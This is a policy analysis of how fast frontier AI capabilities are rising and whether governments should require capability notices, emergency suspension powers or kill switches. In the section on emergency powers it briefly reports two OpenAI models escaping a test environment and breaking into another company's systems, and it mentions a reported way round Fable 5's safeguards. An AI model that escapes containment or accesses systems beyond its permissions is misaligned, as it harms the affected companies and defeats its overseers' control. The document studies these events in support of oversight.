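The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily. Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, compares two estimates of the trend. Epoch estimated 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, estimated 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At either rate, the best score rises about four points between quarterly reports. Fist and colleagues noted in August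 that Epoch's results showed no recent acceleration.

Anthropic's own version of the index rose more abruptly in the spring. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the release of Claude Mythos Preview, reads the company's graph as showing a rise from about 153 points for Claude Opus 4.6 in early February to about 161 for Mythos Preview in early April. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Anthropic also calculated how much the trend had steepened, but the result depended heavily on where it placed the break. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break one model later. An official can infer very little about the next quarter from a trend that changes this much when the break moves by one model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, pointed out that Mythos Preview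 was a single data point, and that the jump could be explained by an unusually large increase in training computation, which Anthropic might not be able to sustain.

There was better evidence of a jump in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute found that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. Two companies trained the models separately, so the results are less likely to be due to an oddity of one training run. Officials who watched only a general index would have missed most of this gain, because the index also includes benchmarks from other fields, which dilute a sharp gain in one.

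Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules a player has to work out by trying things. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 99.9 per cent the same day with different supporting software, including features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working context. Both companies' results came out between 15 July and 15 October, two of the quarterly filing dates in Commerce's 2024 proposal.

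One benchmark can rise this quickly while the general index stays on its trend. Models often score near zero on a hard test until they reach the level it requires, and then scores climb quickly towards the maximum. The July and September results also came from different companies, so they don't show that one developer doubled its own score in six weeks.

Anthropic's figures on its own research show how much the use of AI can change in half a year. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the company as saying that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates closely with staff in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it does none of the measured work with full autonomy. At an even rate of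 growth, the share Claude leads would have risen by 12 or 13 percentage points between two quarterly reports.

The method calls for some caution. Anthropic's researchers drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how much AI each involved, and separate copies of Claude assigned the ratings, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports. Staff may also have handed over more work because they trusted the model more, or because Anthropic had bought more computing power to run it. ARI's four-day filing would capture the rise, but the rise could have happened without a capability jump.

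OpenAI's data are closer to a direct measure of ability on real work. Between March and the autumn, its coding agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of task. iXBT also reported that the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved, which would affect all these rates.

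### Could automated research make jumps frequent?

If AI systems do more of the work in AI research, past trends may be a poor guide to the next quarter. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, make the fullest case for this. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

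They describe a feedback loop in which AI systems that are better at research act as a larger and faster research workforce, and that workforce produces still better systems. They estimate that if models reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading company could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Software improvements could feed back into research almost at once, because a company can put a better model straight to work, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture.

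They list four kinds of friction: new ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and some processes take time. The last matters especially for quarterly reporting, because a major training run can take three months or more. As long as each large gain requires a new run, a company is unlikely to produce many in a quarter. But it may be able to improve the same model repeatedly through tuning and better tools, and nobody knows how much improvement those methods can produce.

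Whether progress then accelerates or fades depends largely on *r*, the return to research effort, which measures the growth of the automated workforce against the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each improvement helps produce the next one faster, and slows if *r* is below 1. Chan and colleagues take their values from a study that used historical data from three areas of AI research and gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The evidence is weak, since the 90 per cent ranges for two of the three areas extend well below 1.

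The average of these central estimates implies that each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half, and a year's progress at the current pace would take five weeks. The early part would look unremarkable in quarterly reports, because the first doubling would take longer than a quarter. But the sixth to ninth doublings together would take just over three months, so a company's software could become sixteen times as efficient between two reports.

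The calculation assumes that AI already does all AI research and that computing power and data do not limit that research. Chan and colleagues accept that productivity gains are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, although they think newer systems are probably getting close. They want governments to consider requiring standardised reports on research automation.

Fist and colleagues write that in the most worrying scenarios, jumps at least as large as Mythos could happen "every week or day". They offer this as a case to prepare for, not a prediction. They also think that even fully automated research might only keep progress at its current rate, because computing power could run short or discoveries could get harder.

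### How strong is the feedback so far?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the loop. They asked when AI progress would keep accelerating even if a company added no more staff or computing power. In their model, this depends on three quantities multiplied together:

- how much algorithms improve in response to more research effort;
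- how much each additional ECI point adds to research effort;
- how many ECI points better algorithms add.

The acceleration sustains itself only if the product of three values exceeds 1: the response of algorithmic efficiency to research effort, the effect of better algorithms on ECI, and the effect of ECI on research productivity. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the first value is about 1. The calculation uses 6.5 for the second, which means that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. Each additional ECI point would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

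Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual effect is about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain.

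However, the average could hide a recent change. If productivity had doubled over the last four of those points, each would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing, and they cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. In a separate note for METR, two of the same researchers said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

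They also expect any acceleration to appear first in narrow skills whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Broader abilities might follow later or not at all. Research on algorithms could therefore speed up a lot without much change in what AI can do in, say, a biology laboratory.

Others doubt that the loop will run away even if it strengthens. The philosopher Toby Ord showed that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time each trip round the loop takes rapidly approaches zero, although growth could still be faster than exponential. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that extra agents and computing power bring more repetition and waste, and predicts progress closer to linear than exponential. Neither argument rules out a few quarters of very fast progress.

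The most direct evidence appeared on 5 November 2026, after METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that share.

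Public data alone would have given weaker evidence of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, traces how the estimates rose over the autumn. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) In late September, the technical document that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the equivalent document for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. The estimate reached 1.9 when METR included models that Anthropic had not released. This is a strong argument for reports that cover internal models, since outsiders could easily have mistaken a real acceleration for one unusual release.

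METR's finding does not prove that progress has entered a self-sustaining acceleration. AI assistance could double a company's pace once without speeding it up further. The benchmarks behind the estimate favour tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate improvement on ordinary work, and the baseline period may have been unusually slow. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

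Sceptics' best evidence comes from work on real tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examined the length of research task that OpenAI's agents could complete inside the company 80 per cent of the time. Between June and October, that length grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's benchmark would predict. This may be because benchmarks leave out much of the mess of real research. The result does not refute METR's finding, because the two concern different companies and different kinds of task. METR's researchers reported on 20 November that capabilities were also getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

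By early December, there was credible evidence that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, but no comparable evidence that the pace had doubled across the industry or doubled again at Anthropic.

### Three kinds of quarter

If progress stays smooth, quarterly reports are enough to track the general level of AI capability. At 14 ECI points a year, the best models gain less than two points during the average 45-day wait, and officials could estimate most of that from earlier reports. Officials would benefit more from a short filing period and reports on unreleased models than from a special notice for every improvement.

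Uneven progress is harder to track. A developer's general score might rise by its usual three or four points while its latest model became much better at finding software flaws. The quarterly report would reveal this, but a gain in the first week of the quarter would go unreported for longer than the average delay, even if it mattered immediately. A capability notice would be most useful here, provided that its trigger covered particular fields as well as the overall score. The record of 2026 best fits this pattern of uneven progress.

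If the pace of AI progress doubles, a quarter contains what used to be six months of progress, so a quarterly report is no more current than a half-yearly one once was. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), argues that governments need monitoring that can detect breaks in a trend as well as extrapolate it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that the available evidence depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer.

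If AI advanced at ten times today's pace, the four-day rule would begin to fail too. A quarter would contain two and a half years of progress at the current rate, and the six days before a notice arrived would contain about two months. Even with the four-day rule, officials would on average be further behind than they are today with quarterly reports filed as soon as each quarter ends. If large gains came every week, a company would also discover the next one before or soon after reporting the last. Government would then need continuous access to the company's results, and it would have to arrange that access while progress was still slow enough for a notice to be useful.

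## What could a government do with earlier warning?

A capability notice could reach officials 40 to 80 days sooner than a quarterly report. In that time, a government could test the model, press the company to guard it better and help defenders repair software that the model might be able to break into. That is too little time to build a testing agency or negotiate an international agreement, so the value of a notice depends largely on what officials have prepared beforehand.

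### What fits into a few weeks

The fastest thing a government could do is pass the warning on. An agency could brief other departments and congressional leaders on the day it received a notice. Even a vague warning can help. A bank regulator who learns that an unreleased model is very good at finding software flaws can ask banks to have staff ready to fix their systems before anyone has identified a particular flaw.

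A company can also tighten some of its security quickly. On the afternoon it files its notice, Larkfield could cut the number of employees who can copy the new model's weights. Protecting the weights against a foreign intelligence service takes much longer because it may require new hardware and buildings. Fist and colleagues want government agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. That work would have to start long before the notice.

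Testing a new model takes weeks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models in the United States, and the AI Security Institute tests them in Britain. It is unclear how long their tests usually last. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that in the weeks before the company launched Claude Fable 5, the two governments, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. An executive order of June 2026 allows the US government up to 30 days with a new model. If Larkfield filed its notice on 24 April and gave testers access at once, a 30-day test would end on 24 May. If officials first heard of the model on 15 July, it would end on 14 August.

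The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time. If a verifier concluded that new capabilities had undermined its earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to report this, and the developer would have three weeks to tell the Under Secretary what it planned to do. This is the closest the bill comes to a capability notice, but it depends on the verifier spotting the gain.

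Diplomacy is slower still. Fist and colleagues want the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare ways of verifying compliance. A few weeks' warning would make little difference to such talks, and American officials would be very unlikely to show China a confidential notice about an unreleased model. Sharing a notice with Britain would be easier, since its AI institute already tests American models.

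The right response also depends on the capability. Fist and colleagues point out that defenders can use a new model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have anything similar, whereas fixing biological vulnerabilities in advance looks much harder. Larkfield's model is good at AI research in general, so there would be nothing to repair. Officials could test the model, ask for better security and watch how the company used it.

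### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

The best real example of a head start for defenders is the limited release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind much of the spring's jump in cyber capability. Anthropic judged a general release too dangerous and instead gave the model to selected organisations, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software.

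| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after launch of Glasswing |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently not public | Anthropic's staff first recognise the model's cyber capability | – |
| Apparently not public | Anthropic first tells US officials about it | – |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing | 0 |
| 22 May | Anthropic reports more than 10,000 serious flaws | 45 |
| 2 June | Glasswing expands; President Trump signs the executive order | 56 |
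| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users | 63 |
| 12 June | Commerce orders Anthropic to suspend foreign access to both models | 66 |
| 1 July | Customers regain access to Fable 5 | 85 |

The two missing dates are needed to work out how much extra warning a capability notice would have given officials. Anthropic said that by the launch the model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, so the company must have known about the capability before 7 April, perhaps several weeks before. If it told officials straight away, a legal duty would have added nothing, but if they learned of the model only shortly before the public did, a four-day deadline might have given them most of those weeks as warning.

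Glasswing began with a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). More than 40 other organisations received access. They used the model to search their own code for flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model found, and the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, according to R&D World (2026).

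Repairs elsewhere lagged far behind discoveries. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, said that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch the flaws. By then, the company had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, but the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found only 97 confirmed repairs. Five months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck calculated that just under 10 per cent of the findings had reached a maintainer and 0.8 per cent, or 202, had been fixed. Mozilla made more repairs than that in Firefox alone, so the count seems to leave out much of the work that partners did on their own products, but a large backlog still remained.

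In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures without seeing the details. The UK AI Security Institute's tests support the claim that the model was unusually capable, but Anthropic is the only source for the total of 10,000 flaws.

Defenders had only nine weeks between the launch and Anthropic's release of a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the public version had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with it. A week before that release, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the invitation followed several weeks of work with the US government, software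 maintainers and others. The added organisations had at most a week with the restricted model before the public one was released.

An earlier notice would have been most useful for organising repairs. Once officials knew that thousands of bug reports were coming, they could have started working out who maintained the most widely used open-source software, which of those projects were understaffed, and how to pay for help. They did not need access to the model to do this.

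### What the June order changed

Eight weeks after Glasswing began, the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directed agencies to organise that kind of work. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with other agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, check them and decide which to patch first. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also had 30 days to issue directives for civilian federal systems and to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools.

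The order also set a deadline of 1 August for a voluntary system of early access. The director of the National Security Agency would use a secret benchmark to decide which models had advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could ask for a decision while a model was still in development. They could then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. They could also work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the examination. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

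Under this system, officials could have had Mythos Preview from 8 March, 30 days before Anthropic gave it to the Glasswing partners. But Anthropic could have declined, because the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or advance approval. The 30 days also count back from a planned release to partners, and a company that intends to keep a model to itself has no such date. If a company postpones the release for the government's review, defenders start work up to a month later. A capability notice avoids this delay because the company can file it without postponing the release.

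### A real suspension order

Ten days after signing the order, the administration took a much less targeted step. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, and it announced the same day that it was doing so. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish it (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*), so most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from Anthropic.

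Anthropic said the letter gave no specific reason. The company believed officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. According to DW, Commerce lifted the restrictions about two and a half weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. The department kept the option of reimposing them. Customers regained access on 1 July, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* records.

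The episode shows that a government can stop the public use of a model within hours, but it raises doubts about how well officials use what they know. US testers had spent weeks with Fable 5 before its launch, yet the company received an unexplained order three days after the launch. Cybersecurity Dive later quoted Anthropic as saying that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers may have thought more highly of the safeguards than the officials who suspended the model did. A capability notice can't prevent that kind of failure unless it reaches the people who make the decision.

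### Proposed emergency powers

The FRONTIER Act would replace this improvisation with a set procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, and in the most urgent cases could skip the usual warning to the developer. The provisional order would take effect on delivery and last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and rule. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time.

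Congressional committees would receive a copy of any order within three days. Courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. A developer that disobeyed an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could face ten years in prison. The bill would also make this procedure the executive branch's only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That could prevent another export-control order like June's if officials cited the same kind of risk.

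Under ARI's more limited proposal, senior officials named in the law could halt development, internal use or release, order particular safeguards, or recall a model on the market. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, in which case it would stay in force for a fixed period while the court considered the case. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

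These time limits affect how useful a notice is. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could issue an order first and use the following weeks to investigate. Under ARI's plan, an order issued at noon on a Friday would expire at noon on Monday unless the government had gone to court by then. An agency would struggle to present substantial evidence if it had first heard of the model that week, but it would have much of its case ready if it had received a notice in April and tested the model in May.

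The AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to maintain the ability to cut off particular users, suspend a model or shut it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could choose a response to suit the threat, starting with measures such as slowing the model or limiting access, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing and companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. If Anthropic had been able to separate foreign users from American ones quickly, June's order might have affected far fewer people.

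Larkfield's April result probably would not justify an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act or ARI's plan. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention faster AI research, and a successful research assignment is weak evidence of imminent severe harm. The notice would have to lead to something milder, such as testing or closer supervision.

### Who would read the notices?

A notice is of little use if nobody at the receiving agency can test the model or act on the result. Fist and colleagues think the US government lacks the institutions to keep up with automated AI research or to coordinate a response. They recommend at least $84 million a year for CAISI, and had earlier proposed a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, suggested $50 million to $100 million a year. It is unclear how far CAISI is from these targets, because reliable current figures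 for its budget and headcount are hard to find.

By a rough estimate, reading notices would take much less work than testing models. *R&D World* cites a tracker that put the typical gap between a leading company's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. If five companies each released a model every 49 days and filed one notice per model, the agency would receive about 37 notices a year. A handful of specialists could read them and ask questions. If every model then needed 30 days of testing, the agency would be testing about three at any time, each requiring experts in several fields. CAISI would need both money and priorities, and notices could help it choose which models to test first.

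Fist and colleagues think CAISI's independence and access matter more than its size. They want it to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, and to place staff inside the companies. Responsibility is currently spread across several agencies. The executive order gives the main roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency. The FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers to Commerce, and the Kill Switch Act would give them to Homeland Security. A notice filed with one department might have to pass through two others before anyone could act on it.

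The government's legal authority is weakest over companies' internal use of their models. June's directive concerned foreign nationals, so a company under a similar order could still let its American staff use a model to build the next one. ARI claimed in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria, but blocking a release doesn't stop internal use either. Notice would also gain officials the most time for models used internally, because no product launch would alert them.

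Supporters of notices can reply that officials need to understand capability gains before they get powers to respond to them. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. In response, Fist and colleagues suggest first working out which research activities are likely to pose severe risks, then shifting resources away from those activities once a company crosses a threshold. Nobody can set such thresholds well without knowing how fast capabilities grow inside companies and what tends to follow a large gain. A year of notices would help officials learn both, even if they had no power to stop anything.

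Information can also create pressure to give the government new powers. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. The bill had still not become law by early December. A confidential notice about a successful test would put much less pressure on Congress than a public disclosure of an alarming incident.

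The reply is therefore persuasive if change is gradual, provided that the law requires a named official to read each notice and funds staff who can question the company. It is much weaker if a dangerous capability arrives before Congress has acted. Officials who received the notice could warn other agencies and ask the company to be careful, but they might have no legal means to make it stop using the model internally.

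## Which measurement could mark a major improvement?

The most workable general trigger is a rise of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) above the level in the company's last notification. This trigger would miss many gains confined to one field, so a law would also need danger thresholds for fields such as cybersecurity. Training computation is easier to count but has become a poor guide to ability. Measures of research automation belong mainly in quarterly reports, because they change late and for many reasons.

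Somebody has to choose the number for any numerical trigger. Epoch AI, which publishes the ECI, accepts that there is no single, objective measure of long-term AI improvement.

### Training computation and "effective compute"

Developers can estimate the computation in a training run before they start it. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the American threshold of 10²⁶.

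A trigger based on computation would miss most gains from better tools and light tuning. Estimates in a 2026 table from Epoch AI suggest that computation has become only loosely related to ability, even for newly trained models.

| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
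| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.7 |

GPT-5 scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5 with about a sixth of the computation. Epoch marks its estimate for GPT-5 as speculative, but if it is right, OpenAI trained one of the strongest models of 2025 without reaching the American threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, then almost matched GPT-5's score with less computation than the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

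"Effective compute" tries to correct for better methods:

effective compute = training operations × efficiency gain since a reference date

If a company uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations and its methods need only a third as much computation as those of the reference date, its effective compute is 6 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers once used this measure in their safety policies to decide when a model needed new tests.

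Efficiency gains are hard to measure because the result can depend on the size of the model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the gain by the computation needed to reach a fixed score, so if a company needs half as much as a year ago, its efficiency has doubled. The paper cites a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A company could therefore defend very different figures for its efficiency gain.

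To get an accurate number, the company might also have to train extra models that it would never use. The measure also tracks how much computation it takes to reach an old level of ability. The computation needed to score 50 per cent on a test could fall sharply while the best achievable score stays at 75 per cent. Computation is still a sensible way to decide which companies a law covers, but it is a poor way to detect a capability jump.

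### A five-point rise in the ECI

The ECI measures performance directly. Epoch fits an S-shaped curve to the scores on each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. Epoch AI estimates these values together, using models that have taken the same tests. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In theory, a five-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch says five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when it launched the index.

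A simple rule would require a notice whenever

new score − last notified score ≥ 5

OpenAI is a good test case because it has released so many models. Starting from GPT-4, the rule gives six notices. The scores for o3-pro and GPT-6 Astra come from other Epoch figures. Where OpenAI released two versions on one day, the table uses the lower-scoring version that crosses the line.

| Notice | Model | Release | Score | Gain since last notified level |
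|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.82 | – |
| 1 | o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.85 | 10.0 |
| 2 | o1 | December 2024 | 142.74 | 6.9 |
| 3 | o3-pro | June 2025 | about 148.0 | 5.3 |
| 4 | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.75 | 5.8 |
| 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.29 | 7.5 |
| 6 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 167 | 5.7 |

OpenAI would have filed its notices before these release dates, since it would have tested each model before launch. From September 2024, the notices would have come about every five months on average. Epoch's table stops in June 2026 and has no score for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out between GPT-5.5 Pro and Astra. Including Sol would not change the total number of notices, though it might have triggered the sixth one instead of Astra.

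A three-point rule would have produced nine notices. The first would have been for the August 2024 update to GPT-4o, because the version released in May fell 0.04 points short. After that, notices would have come about every three months, so the rule would have been hardly more selective than a quarterly report.

The rule has to measure gains from the last notified level. Between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, OpenAI's best score rose by 18.6 points, more than the entire gain from GPT-4 to o1. But no single release beat the previous best by five points, and the largest step, for o3, was 4.4 points. If the law had compared each model only with OpenAI's previous best, OpenAI would not have had to send a notice in those sixteen months. A company could also avoid notification under such a rule by splitting a large gain into several small ones.

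Comparing each model with the previous release would cause the opposite problem. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a weaker model aimed at coding, two days before o3, so o3 would have shown a jump of 9.6 points.

If quarterly reports also included an up-to-date ECI score, the law could let each report reset the notified level. Officials would then learn of gradual progress from these reports, and a five-point gain would usually mean an abrupt change, because the best models gain only about 3.5 points in an ordinary quarter. Without such scores, the level should change only when the company files a notice.

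### When a fraction of a point decides

After the notice for GPT-5.2, the next model needed 158.75 points to trigger another. GPT-5.5 scored 158.63, missing the threshold by 0.12. If Epoch's scores are first rounded to one decimal place, it misses by 0.2. If they are rounded to whole numbers, GPT-5.2 has 154 points and GPT-5.5 has 159, and OpenAI has to send a notice. OpenAI would still have notified officials under any of these methods, because it released the higher-scoring GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day, but a company with only one new model might not have had to.

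Epoch's updates can also change the outcome, because it estimates all the scores jointly and new results for other models can shift old scores. In June 2026, the index put Claude Fable 5 first with 161 points and GPT-5.5 Pro second with 160, according to the news site ProPakistani. Epoch's later table reverses the order, with GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29 and Fable 5 at 161.00. The change in GPT-5.5 Pro's score is several times the margin by which GPT-5.5 missed.

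Earlier models' scores also matter, because each notice sets the level for the next. If o3-pro's score were just 0.3 lower, GPT-5 would trigger the third notice instead, in August 2025. GPT-5.2 would then need no notice, and GPT-5.3-Codex would trigger the fourth in February 2026. There would still be six notices, so the rule is fairly reliable in how often it makes a company report, but much less so in which models trigger a notice.

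The benchmarks behind the index also change. Epoch AI listed 41 in one description and used more than 50 in a later table. Epoch says it may revisit the two models that anchor the scale, which could change the size of a point. A law should therefore name a fixed edition of the index, require the company to calculate both scores with it, and forbid rounding before the comparison. The regulator could adopt a new edition once or twice a year and restate each company's notified level at the same time.

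That would remove accidental changes in the rule, but measurement error would remain. Suppose the threshold is a gain of five points and the error in a measured gain has a standard deviation of two points. A model with a true gain of four points would trigger a notice about 31 per cent of the time, and a model with a true gain of six would fail to trigger one equally often. Repeated testing would add false alarms. A version with a true gain of two points has a 7 per cent chance of a measured gain of at least five, but if a company tests ten such versions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one reaches the threshold is about half.

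Epoch's published uncertainty ranges are wide, such as 156.4 to 165.9 for GPT-5.5. Part of the error probably cancels out when two models are scored on the same tests, so a comparison may be more accurate than the separate ranges suggest.

The central estimate is the best choice, provided the company can correct a notice later. A rule based on the top of the range could require a notice for a model the company had already reported, because the top of GPT-5.2's range is more than six points above its score. A rule based on the bottom would not have required a notice even for GPT-5.5 Pro, whose range starts at 158.43.

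A larger weakness of the ECI is its generality. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch also requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model, and it lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview without a score. Epoch publishes the code, so a company could score an unreleased model itself, but it would first have to run enough of the benchmarks.

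### A doubling of the time horizon

A time-horizon rule is easier to explain to a legislator. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the 50 per cent horizon is the length at which that curve passes through one half. The number of doublings is

log₂(new horizon ÷ last notified horizon)

and the law would require a notice when this reaches 1. The rule would detect the growing ability to do long pieces of work, which matters a great deal for AI research. It would miss a model that remained limited to short tasks but became much better at a dangerous one, such as answering questions about a pathogen.

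Measurement error is also a serious problem. METR's central estimate of the time horizon is higher for GPT-5 than for o3, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the estimates don't establish that the horizon doubled between the two models.

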